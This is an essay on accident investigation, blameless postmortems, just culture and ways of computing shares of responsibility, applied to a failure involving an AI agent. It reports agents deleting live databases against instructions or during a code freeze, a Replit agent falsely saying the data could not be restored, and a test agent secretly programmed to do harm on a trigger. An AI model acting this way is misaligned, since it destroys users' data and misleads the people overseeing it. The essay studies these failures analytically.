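On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving at 39 mph. Uber's safety operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking down at her phone until about one second before the impact. The full report is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

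The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, including poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Roads & Bridges' *NTSB determines probable cause of Uber automated test vehicle crash in Arizona* gives the remaining factors as Herzberg's impairment, her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing. The list omits the driving system's own failure to avoid Herzberg and mentions the system only as something the operator should have been watching.

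The outcomes of the criminal cases roughly matched the Board's ranking, which put the operator ahead of Uber. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that prosecutors had said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The Board's ranking can't explain the decision about Uber, because the Board did not vote on its findings until November 2019. The article's headline also named Uber before the operator, reversing the Board's order, so reporters do sometimes look beyond the probable cause.

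### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders in 2011, and the French investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report the next year.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and neither copilot had practised flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and in less than a minute the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly safely. It then stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The warning's design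 also made it stop if the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still stalled.

The BEA's conclusions came in two layers. It first listed six events in order: the inconsistent airspeed readings, the control inputs that destabilised the flight path, the crew's failure to connect the lost readings with the right procedure, the second copilot's late reaction to the climb, the crew's failure to recognise the approaching stall, and their failure to diagnose it once it had begun. Five of the six concern the crew. The BEA then explained these events by a combination of factors, and many of those lay outside the cockpit:

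- Nobody's feedback systems had picked up that crews repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, or made sure that crews knew the risk from iced probes.
- The copilots had no high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.
- Confusion and shock weakened the way the two copilots shared their tasks.
- The cockpit did not clearly display the airspeed inconsistencies that the computers had identified.
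- The crew did not act on the stall warning. Possible reasons included too little exposure to stalls in training, brief earlier warnings that might have seemed false, the lack of any visual confirmation, and guidance bars on the display that may have suggested the crew's inputs were right.

FlightGlobal called this statement of causes unusual in its style and presentation, and it is hard to condense into a headline. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) summed up the investigators' findings as pilots responding "clumsily" to iced-up sensors and failing to respond to stall alerts. That summary roughly covers the first layer and omits the second. This supports IFALPA's complaint about how people read such reports, although the first layer would have looked the same under any heading.

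The French criminal courts took much longer. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, and an appeal chamber revived it in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. The presiding judge, Sylvie Daunis, found that Airbus had been negligent in four ways and Air France in one, but held that "a probable causal link isn't sufficient" for a criminal conviction. A probable link would have been enough for a contributing factor under Annex 13. The court still held both companies liable in civil law for the damage.

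Prosecutors appealed ten days later, although at the trial they had themselves concluded that the evidence was too weak. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France, and most of them have a counterpart in what the BEA had written 14 years earlier:

| The BEA in 2012 | The Court of Appeal in 2026 |
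|---|---|
| The cockpit did not clearly display the airspeed inconsistency | Airbus should have added a message explaining the failure once the first incidents had affected three probes |
| The accident did not bear out the assumptions behind rating lost airspeed as "major" | Airbus underrated the failure by keeping it at "major" instead of "hazardous" |
| The crew had too little exposure to stalls in training | Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident |
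| Feedback systems missed a recurring problem | Airbus was slow to inform airlines, and Air France took too little account of its own crews' incidents in 2008 and 2009 |
| The copilots had no relevant high-altitude training | Air France's training was missing or unsuitable |

The court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible. It also rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' faults alone had caused the crash. On the stall procedure, it relied on experts who thought the aircraft could still be recovered at 35,000 feet.

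It is hard to show that the lack of a message certainly contributed to the deaths, because a crew that did not respond to 54 seconds of stall warning might have missed a new message too. The court answered that the message should have appeared in the first seconds, before the confusion set in, and would have let the crew react properly. That is plausible, but two courts that both found negligence disagreed about whether its link to the deaths was certain. The BEA did not have to settle this, because it only needed to find that a clearer display would have improved the crew's chances.

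Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000 and must pay the costs of the proceedings, according to a second document from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). Both said they would appeal to France's highest court. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that the fines amount to a few minutes of either company's revenue and that analysts did not expect the ruling to change regulators' views of the crash.

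Yet the conviction mattered a great deal to the families. After the acquittal, their lawyer said they had been waiting for the word "guilty", which no Annex 13 report can contain. After the conviction, the president of the victims' association said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL, which had joined the case as a civil party, welcomed the judgment because it did not reduce the accident to isolated human error. So not all pilots oppose blame. The union wanted the court to look at the wider causes that IFALPA wants investigators to emphasise, and was content for it to fault the companies behind them.

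In another case, a Paris court convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter in September 2026 over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight, which killed all 116 people on board. Swiftair owned the aircraft (France-Guyane, *Ouagadougou-Alger*, 2026). Annex 13 keeps blame out of the investigators' work, but it does not protect companies from prosecution.

### The deleted database as an accident report

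An investigator following ICAO's advice might list the contributing factors in the deleted-database example like this, with a recommendation for each:

| Contributing factor | What its absence would have changed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine days of failed backups without anyone noticing | Severity of the loss | Engineer's company: make sure that failed backups raise an alarm |
| A credential for test work that also opened the live database | Probability of the deletion | Engineer's company: limit each credential to its task |
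| The agent's decision to continue, without asking, after noticing that the name did not match | Probability of the deletion | Agent's developer: make the agent stop and ask when it detects a mismatch |
| A delete command with no confirmation step | Probability of the deletion | Hosting company: protect live data against a single mistaken command |

The investigator can list the missing confirmation step as a contributing factor without deciding whether the hosting company was at fault. The investigator can also list the agent, even though it cannot owe any of the $200,000, but the list does not help anyone decide who should pay.

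One objection is that such a list hides the main failing. The agent deleted the database despite a clear warning, yet its decision appears in the third row, between a carelessly handled credential and a missing prompt. The agent's developer could truthfully tell customers that its product was one of four factors. Under comparative fault, the developer would at least have to argue that its share of the fault was small.

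Defenders of the practice reply that investigators set priorities through their recommendations. ICAO tells investigators to address each one to a specific authority, which has 90 days to report what it is doing or explain why it will do nothing. Investigators issue urgent recommendations before the investigation ends. ICAO also has a category for recommendations of global concern, which address systemic deficiencies that are likely to recur with serious consequences and need quick action.

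By those criteria, the hosting company's command could come first in the deleted-database example, because changing it would protect every customer from mistakes by both people and agents, while the backup alarm would protect only one company. This order has little to do with who behaved worst, because the best place to prevent the next accident is often not where the worst conduct occurred.

The reply works only if readers can see the priorities and somebody acts on them. The BEA's first recommendations after Air France 447 were about flight recorders and the beacons used to find them, which would have shortened the search but could not have saved the aircraft. A reader who took the order as a ranking would have been badly misled. The BEA also asked again for cameras that record the instrument panel, and complained that ten years of similar recommendations had brought no real progress. Recommendations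 are not binding, and a recipient can answer one by explaining within 90 days why it will take no action, whereas Tesla cannot answer a $243 million judgment that way.

Investigators could reduce the problem by saying which factors they think mattered most for prevention, and why, without needing to assign percentages or name a single probable cause. They would also need to keep details that neutral wording tends to lose, above all what the agent had noticed. "The live database's name did not match the request" is accurate and blames nobody, but the developer can't tell from it what to fix. Because the agent noticed the mismatch and carried on, the developer needs to change how the agent responds to a mismatch rather than improve its ability to detect one.

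## Blameless postmortems and just culture

Blameless postmortems are meant to make it safe for the person who triggered a failure to tell reviewers what happened. When a website goes down, the reviewers are usually that person's colleagues, and much of what they need to know is in that person's memory. Air accident investigators, by contrast, come from an independent authority and have flight recorders to work from.

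### The case from Etsy and Google

John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, made an influential argument for blameless postmortems in 2012, which he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. It describes a cycle that begins when managers punish, shame or retrain an engineer who contributed to a failure. Engineers then trust managers less and stop giving details of what they did and saw. Managers come to know less about how people actually do the work, and engineers hear less about weaknesses that haven't yet caused trouble. Errors become more likely, and the next one restarts the cycle.

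Allspaw argues for these steps but does not measure them. His argument depends most on the claim that punishment makes people stay silent. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, cites a 50% drop in incident reports after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss.

To avoid the cycle, Etsy let engineers give a detailed account without fear of punishment. The account covers:

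- what they did, and when
- what effects they saw
- what they expected to happen
- what they had assumed
- how they understood the order of events at the time

Logs can supply most of the first item, but they rarely record expectations and assumptions. An engineer who fears being fired has good reason not to mention those.

Allspaw wants these details because they lead to what safety researchers call the "second story". In the first story, human error is the cause of the failure, while in the second, the error is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation. Cook and Woods (1998) applied the distinction to medicine in *A Tale of Two Stories*. Notorious accidents, such as an operation on the wrong leg, look so easy to prevent in hindsight that people stop at "human error". Close study of ordinary practice reveals many small hazards and the habits staff have developed to cope with them.

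In an article introducing its guide for postmortem facilitators, Etsy (2016) describes an engineer called Phil who released a change that caused a nine-minute outage. "I just wasn't paying attention, I guess," he told the meeting. "This is on me." His colleagues were ready to write down "engineer error" and go back to work, but the facilitator asked him to go through what he had done. Two people had reviewed the change. Phil had waited for the automated tests and read the results page, which he thought showed zero failures but actually showed eight. Most of the people in the room also misread the number, which was in a small italic font with slashed zeros, and telling Phil to be more careful would not have made the page easier to read.

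Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), sets out rules for blameless postmortems. Teams agree in advance which events require one. Common triggers are serious downtime, any loss of data, a slow recovery, a monitoring failure, and an on-call engineer having to step in. The deleted-database example would meet at least two of these, because data was lost and the backup failures went unnoticed. The team records what happened, the impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up work. Senior engineers then check that the analysis is deep enough and the planned fixes are suitable, and the team shares the result widely. The postmortem must identify causes "without indicting any individual or team for bad or inappropriate behavior".

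In postmortem meetings, Google emphasizes preventive action, while Etsy puts learning first. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment*, written after one of Allspaw's workshops, goes further than Etsy and leaves decisions about fixes to a later session. It also advises facilitators to ask for descriptions and avoid asking "why?", which invites speculation and blame. When Jer Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had acted as it did, it listed the rules it had broken.

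Supporters say blameless postmortems make people more accountable. Allspaw writes that engineers are "very much on the hook" for making Etsy safer, because nobody knows an error better than the person who made it. Dekker argues that blame can make people less accountable, because they give fewer accounts of what they did and take less part in improvements. If accountability means explaining what one did and helping to put it right, these arguments are convincing. But many people also use the word to mean suffering consequences, which blameless postmortems deliberately reduce.

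The companies' own evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that Etsy's staff voluntarily warn one another about their errors. Google describes an engineer who took down a critical service for four minutes, then explained the incident at a company meeting to huge applause. That engineer had tested the change thoroughly and reversed it quickly, so the story is weak evidence of how Google treats someone who was careless. Google also credits its postmortems with reducing outages, but the chapter gives no figures.

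### Where the protection stops

Allspaw asks whether a blameless postmortem lets everyone off the hook, answers "No", and then adds "Well, maybe." He says Etsy wants a "just culture", a term that usually means something narrower than freedom from blame. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) considered a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable. He wanted sanctions for the few people who commit sabotage or break rules recklessly, partly because their colleagues usually know who they are and lose faith in a system that ignores them.

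David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into American healthcare, sorts conduct into three categories. PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007) includes these examples:

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A driver goes over the speed limit without meaning to | Improve the system around the person |
| At-risk behaviour | A nurse skips one of two identity checks because the patient is familiar | Coach the person and redesign the work |
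| Recklessness | A drunk driver puts other people on the road in danger | Punish |

Marx judges people by the risk they chose to take, not by the outcome, so a surgeon who recklessly skips a safety check should face the same response whether or not skipping it harms the patient. A civil court, by contrast, compares fault only after somebody has suffered a loss.

Marx admits that the boundaries between the categories depend partly on local custom. Everyone would call a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing before an operation. Yet doctors on ward rounds follow hand hygiene standards only about half the time, and hospitals tolerate it.

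Reason instead asks a series of questions. Did the person intend the act, and the harm? Had they taken unauthorised drugs? Did they knowingly break a safety procedure, and was that procedure workable? If the answers don't settle the matter, he applies the "substitution test", which he credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone in the same line of work with comparable qualifications and experience. If the replacement would probably have acted the same way, given how events looked at the time, blame serves no purpose.

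A person who fails the test may still be blameless. A technician's faulty wiring contributed significantly to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained technician would have done better, but this one was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason attributes the error to the system. Other cases are less clear. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 approaching Nairobi misheard an altitude, and the crew came out of cloud a little more than 200 feet above the ground. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason thinks that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless, though he bases this on experience rather than a count.

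In the deleted-database example, the engineer might pass the substitution test easily. If the company issued only one kind of credential, most engineers would have used it.

The test is harder to apply to the agent because it isn't clear who would count as comparable. The developer could replay the situation with a hundred copies of the same model, which nobody can do with a person. But if ninety of them deleted the database, that would show only that the behaviour is typical of the model, because the copies all come from the same training. The same result from a hundred qualified engineers would lead us to conclude that the situation was a trap. Comparing the agent with a careful human contractor, or with other developers' agents, would reveal more.

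Reason's next question, whether the person's training was deficient, has the opposite problem. The answer will nearly always be yes for an AI agent, because almost everything it does badly can be traced to its training or design. That answer gives the investigator a reason to look at the developer, but it does not establish whether the developer was careless.

### Who draws the line

Dekker objects that these schemes leave open who sorts the behaviour, even though that role gives a person power over the others. In a remark quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he calls it "really quite useless" to tell organisations to divide behaviour into errors, at-risk acts and recklessness.

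Dekker illustrates this with a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or immediately after his operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Dekker says the deaths could also be evidence of poor support for doctors arriving from abroad, a lack of regular skills checks, or a hospital that gave a surgeon medical students in place of junior doctors. Each account suggests a different remedy. He concludes that culpability is a judgment people make afterwards, not a property of the act.

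That is true, but some of those judgments are still better than others. Before the prosecution, a professional college had found that the surgeon managed seven cases incompetently, and better support for new arrivals would not have made that finding wrong. Dekker accepts that organisations have to make such judgments, but he objects to guidance that treats the line as already drawn, and he wants practitioners' peers to help decide. Reason also suggests a "jury" of peers for some of his questions, so the two are closer than the dispute implies.

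In the deleted-database example, the agent's developer would be well placed to analyse the agent's decision, because it has the model and knows how the model was trained. But it also has a financial reason to call the decision an understandable error, or to emphasise the customer's credential. Dekker warns of a similar conflict of interest when a regulator helps prosecute a worker for an accident that its own weak oversight made more likely. A jury of peers would not solve the problem, because the agent has no peers except perhaps other copies of itself.

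### The good-intentions premise

According to Google, a blameless postmortem assumes that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". Allspaw assumes only that a person's action made sense to them at the time, because otherwise they would not have taken it. This is close to true by definition, and it applies even to drunk drivers. An investigator can then look for why the action made sense without assuming, as Google does, that the person's character and judgment were good.

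The first half of Google's assumption, that everyone involved had good intentions, is usually reasonable for colleagues. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), a magazine issue from the European air traffic organisation, includes a manifesto stating that people mostly go to work to do a good job and that nobody goes to work to be involved in an accident. An employer has usually interviewed its engineers, trained them and watched them work, often for years. The engineers also suffer from their own mistakes, since an outage may wake them in the night. Even if the assumption is wrong about a few people, it may still be worth making if it leads everyone else to give franker accounts.

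Assuming good intentions is a poor way to find the few people who lack them, however. In 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, turned out to have planted a back door in the software after spending about two years earning the project's trust. A review that assumed good intentions would have missed the deliberate deception behind the incident.

The second half of the assumption is weaker even for colleagues, because well-meaning people make bad decisions with good information. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says accidents happen because people believe that the accident is impossible, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that the result they want is well worth the risk. The last belief can be sensible, but it can also be reckless, especially if somebody else bears the risk.

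Most of the reasons for trusting colleagues don't apply to an AI agent, which has no career to protect or sleep to lose. Developers train agents to be helpful and test them before release, which gives some evidence of how a particular model tends to behave. But someone has to gather that evidence for each model, and a model that behaves well in tests may not do so in an unusual situation with a live database.

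The claim about information fits even less well. The agent in the invented example had the information that mattered, since it had noticed the wrong name. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* makes a similar point about the PocketOS agent, which had a written instruction not to do what it did. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes another case, in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got everything back. If an employee had made that false claim, a manager might have suspected a cover-up. The agent may have been guessing, and an investigator who assumes either good or bad faith will not find out whether it was.

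*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers a better starting point because it directs investigators to the training, development and design choices that make an agent prone to incidents. It also notes that public incident databases usually lack the agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a task. A chain of thought may be incomplete or misleading, but it gives investigators something to check. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent".

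Writers in the EUROCONTROL issue disagree about whether just culture needs to change. Federico Franchina, a professor of transport law, would keep the principle but take account of AI as another participant. The air traffic controllers Marc Baumgartner and Stathis Malakis lean towards redefining it, because it was a response to human fallibility. Both articles are mainly about the people who work with AI. Just culture protects conduct that fits a person's "experience and training", and Baumgartner and Malakis say that controllers receive no formal training in AI and its limitations. The engineer in the deleted-database example could make the same defence if nobody had explained what an agent might do with a broad credential.

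### Blame, wording and confession

J. Paul Reed argues in TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does* that no postmortem is ever blameless. He says people blame to relieve pain and discomfort, so a team that forbids blame is only pretending to be blameless. He wants teams to be "blame aware", which means noticing blame, allowing some of it, and then moving the discussion on. This practical advice is sounder than his claim that blaming comes from millions of years of evolution, for which he cites research from a TED talk. Reed objects more to the name than to the method, since PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* adopts the "blame aware" idea and Allspaw had already accepted that hindsight bias would continue to affect people's judgment.

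Reed also describes a company whose postmortems stayed hostile despite efforts to improve them. It turned out that a senior vice president was holding weekly meetings where staff had to explain outages and "take responsibility". Promising not to blame people in one meeting does little good if they are punished for their answers in another. This is a bigger problem in the deleted-database example, because the failure involves several companies. The engineer's employer can promise not to punish the engineer, but that promise does not protect the hosting company or the agent's developer from a customer's lawsuit. An ordinary company's postmortem also usually lacks the legal protection that keeps NTSB reports out of civil trials.

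Another objection is that blameless writing can hide who did what. Salesforce's *From Blame to Blameless* advises teams to change their language, beginning with the word "postmortem". A writer who takes such advice too far may produce sentences like "The database was deleted", which avoids blame but omits who sent the command. Google says blameless postmortems are hard to write because the format "clearly identifies the actions that led to the incident". Its example does not show how to identify those actions without blame. In it, an engineer's angry demand to rewrite a backend system becomes a polite suggestion, and neither version describes anything a person did wrong.

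Allspaw's list is a better answer to the objection because it starts with what the engineer did and when. Writers can name whoever acted without judging them. For example, "The agent deleted the live database" is no harsher than "The live database was deleted," and it also shows who acted.

People may also blame themselves too much. LeadDev's *5 takeaways from running 50 postmortems* (2024), by a former Etsy facilitator, reports that participants are much less forgiving of themselves than of others, especially when one person's action was decisive in an outage. When someone says "could have" or "should have", the facilitator pauses the meeting to say this is unnecessary. The facilitator also suggests letting the person go through the whole incident with a smaller group beforehand.

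This is kind, and it also protects the investigation. Phil's apology was sincere but inaccurate, because he had read the test results before releasing his change. It nearly ended the discussion. The PocketOS agent's confession sounded complete but explained little about the causes, and it had a similar effect outside the company. Telling an agent that it won't be punished may achieve nothing. But going back through the events in order, as Phil's facilitator did, should work at least as well with an agent as with a person, because investigators can compare each step with the logs.

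### The deleted database as a blameless postmortem

The engineer's company might write this:

> An AI agent deleted the live database while cleaning up an old test database. Backups had been failing for nine days, and the loss came to $200,000. Four conditions contributed. The engineer gave the agent a credential that also opened the live database, which was more access than the task needed. The agent noticed that the database's name did not match the request, but nothing made it stop, and it sent the delete command. The hosting company's system ran the command without asking for confirmation. No alarm had warned the team about the failed backups, so they discovered the problem only when they tried to use them. The company will limit each credential to one task and add an alarm for failed backups. It has asked the agent's developer to make the agent stop and ask when names do not match, and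 the hosting company to add a confirmation step.

This version names whoever acted, and it would help prevent a repeat. Its treatment of the agent's failure to ask is uneven:

| Point about the agent | Does the postmortem include it? |
|---|---|
| It noticed the mismatch before acting | Yes |
| It deleted the database anyway | Yes |
| It did not ask the engineer first | Only by implication, in "Nothing made the agent stop" |
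| What it took the mismatch to mean | No |
| A careful contractor would have asked | No |

The fourth row is a gap even by Allspaw's standards, because his list includes assumptions. The agent may have taken the name for an outdated label, treated the credential as permission, or ignored the mismatch. The developer would need a different fix for each. If the company can't find out which it was, it should at least record that in the postmortem.

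The omission in the last row is deliberate. According to a table that Allspaw reproduces from the book *Behind Human Error*, saying what people should have done does not explain why they did something else. An engineer who has just lost a database also already knows that asking would have been better, so being told again only adds embarrassment.

With an AI agent, the same statement is more useful. "The agent should have asked before deleting a database with the wrong name" gives the developer a standard to build and test against. It also shows customers whether the developer accepts that going ahead was wrong. The statement finds fault without punishing anyone, and an editor who applied Google's rule strictly would probably delete it.

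## Whether shares of responsibility can be computed

Jurors have to assign percentages of responsibility, while accident investigators and people who write blameless postmortems avoid them. The case for avoiding them would be strong if no correct percentage existed. Jurors' answers vary widely, but this doesn't show that there is no correct answer, since people's guesses about the weight of an ox vary too. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can define a share of responsibility precisely enough to calculate it. Researchers have two main definitions, one from the theory of causation and one from game theory, and these often give different numbers for the same failure.

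### Two ways to calculate

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, none of them was, and the but-for test finds that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead count how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive. They define a party's degree of responsibility as

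1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is zero and each winning voter's degree is 1. A party that did not help cause the outcome gets 0.

The definition also covers the thousand purchasing agents that together caused a shortage. Suppose any 900 of their orders would have emptied the warehouse. One agent's order becomes decisive only if 100 others are removed, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/101. The but-for test would give each agent zero.

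The game-theoretic definition is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine adding the parties' acts one at a time and noting how much the loss grows with each. The result depends on the order, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. If v(S) is the loss that the acts in a group S would produce by themselves, party i's share is the average, over all orders, of

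v(acts before i, plus i's act) − v(acts before i).

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that only this method satisfies a short list of axioms. One of them is that a party whose act never adds to the loss gets no share of the responsibility.

The two definitions give different results in a variation on the deleted-database example. An engineer issues a credential that grants too much access, and two agents, A and B, each use it to send a delete command at the same moment. Either command alone would have deleted the database, but neither would have worked without the credential.

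| Act | Other changes needed to make it decisive | Degree of responsibility | Orders in which it completes the loss | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-broad credential | 0 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| Agent A's command | 1 | 1/2 | 1 of 6 | 1/6 |
| Agent B's command | 1 | 1/2 | 1 of 6 | 1/6 |

The credential was decisive as things stood, while A's command would have been decisive only without B's. The Shapley shares depend on how often each factor completes the loss across the six possible orders. A's command completes it in one order, when the credential comes first and B's command comes last. The credential completes it in the four orders where at least one command comes before it.

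The Shapley shares sum to one because exactly one act completes the loss in each order, and that act is assigned the whole loss. The degrees are calculated separately for each party, and the definition doesn't require them to sum to one. Here they sum to two. If the loss were $200,000, a court that charged each party its degree times the loss would collect $400,000.

Degrees have an advantage when comparing different failures. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that a degree is meant to be comparable across models, while a Shapley-based value only compares parties within one model. But a degree can hide how many others were involved. Chockler and Halpern note that a winning voter has a degree of 1 whether the vote was 1–0 or 100–99, although the voter may well feel less responsible in the larger election. The Shapley shares would be 1 and 1/100, and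 Halpern was already working on a definition that used the Shapley value to distinguish such cases.

### The deleted database in numbers

In the original deleted-database example, the full $200,000 loss needed all four conditions, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the conditions are added one at a time, the loss reaches $200,000 only when the last is added. Each condition is last in six of the 24 possible orders, so each has a Shapley share of 1/4.

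Neither definition can show who was at fault, because neither includes a standard of conduct. The numbers would be the same if the agent had noticed nothing, and whether or not a contract required the hosting company to have a confirmation step.

The size of a contribution can drop out too. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumping 100, when the porch can bear only 999. Many people would hold the first person more responsible. But each load was necessary, so both people have a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. (The paper gives both a degree of 1/2, which doesn't follow from its own definition.)

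Chockler and Halpern account for what a party knew with another measure, the "degree of blame". The term is narrower than ordinary blame and means the degree of responsibility the party should have expected, given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

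Suppose the agent, having seen the wrong name, thought there was a 30% chance that this was the live database and expected nothing to stop the command. Its degree of blame for the deletion would be 0.3. An agent that had noticed nothing might have a degree close to zero. This measure is closer to how people judge such conduct, but an investigator would have to find out what the agent believed, perhaps from the agent itself, and decide whether to use that or what it should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe the same choice for a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its documented side effects. A lawyer who argued that the doctor should have known about them would be arguing about fault.

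The calculation can also include fault directly. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, use a weighted Shapley value to divide damage by both causation and degree of misconduct. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this method matches the two steps in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which apportions damage first by causation and then by responsibility.

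The causal step is useful when the parties contributed to different parts of the loss. If working backups would have cut the loss to $20,000, the failed backups contributed only to the other $180,000. Even with equal weights, the backups would therefore account for less of the loss ($45,000) than the credential, the agent's command or the missing confirmation step (about $51,700 each).

The second step adds less, because when every act was necessary for the same loss, the weighted shares are proportional to the weights. If a jury gave the four acts weights of 10, 40, 20 and 30, the formula would return 10%, 40%, 20% and 30%, so the jury would already have decided the shares by choosing the weights.

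The result also depends on how the parties are counted. The engineer's company is responsible for both the credential and the backups. Counting them as separate acts with equal shares gives the company half the loss, or $100,000. Counting the company once leaves three necessary parties and reduces its share to a third, or about $66,700.

### Audita

In August 2026 two engineers at Duke University proposed a system that calculates causal contributions and tests for fault separately. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, designed it for groups of AI agents and robots whose makers, operators and insurers would all have reasons to blame one another. It works in five steps:

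1. Each agent signs every message it sends, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect the message should have. Audita seals the messages into a record that makes later changes detectable.
2. After a failure, Audita checks whether each command's stated effect actually happened and reached the harmful outcome. It drops commands that had no effect. If agent B's delete command arrived after A's had already removed the database, B's command would go no further.
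3. Audita looks for the smallest sets of remaining acts whose removal would have prevented the outcome. It grades each set 1/(|X*| + |W*|), where |X*| is the number of acts removed and |W*| is the number of other acts it has to hold as they were. A party gets the highest grade of any set that includes one of its acts.
4. Audita re-runs the events without those acts. It reports them as causes only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a margin set in advance.
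5. The verdict states which duties each party had, whether it breached them, how far it contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. A party is culpable only if it breached a duty and also contributed.

The grades in the third step are a version of Chockler and Halpern's degrees. Du and Chen do not treat them as shares and note that they "need not sum to one". Two simultaneous delete commands would each get 1/2, as in the table above. A failure to act can also be a cause, but only if somebody had registered a duty to act. In the deleted-database example, the hosting company's missing confirmation step would count only if the register of duties required one.

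Audita handles the agent's own conduct better. The engineer's company could register a duty not to delete any database the request did not name. Audita would then compare the request with the command and find a breach without relying on the agent's account of what it had noticed.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems, with faults deliberately added. The team had a planner, three solvers, a verifier and an aggregator, which had to combine the solvers' answers correctly. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the aggregator were responsible, so naming a single culprit would almost always have left somebody out. The researchers measured error by adding up the differences between each method's grades and the correct ones:

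| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model acting as judge | 0.589 |
| Removing one act at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita made no errors in simulated robot accidents modelled on public accident records. It also named nobody in 300 accidents that had no culprit, whereas the language-model judges always named someone, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE".

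These results are less impressive than they look, because the grades treated as correct were themselves Chockler–Halpern degrees, adjusted for duty. A correctly calculated Shapley share can therefore count as an error. The tests show that Audita applies its chosen definition accurately, but they can't show that the definition is right. The Shapley value also did better than Audita when the team used the smallest of the three language models tested.

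Audita's results depend heavily on the duties. Without them, its error on the mathematics problems rose to 0.408, the same as for removing one act at a time. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, keeping the causal facts fixed, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. People still have to write the rules that Audita uses to check an agent's conduct.

A simulated attack shows why it matters to separate causation from culpability. One agent was secretly programmed to do harm whenever it received a message from an innocent agent, so the message was a but-for cause of the harm. In all 600 incidents that used this trick or a similar one, the innocent agent received the highest causal grade, 1.0, but Audita never found it culpable, because it had broken no duty.

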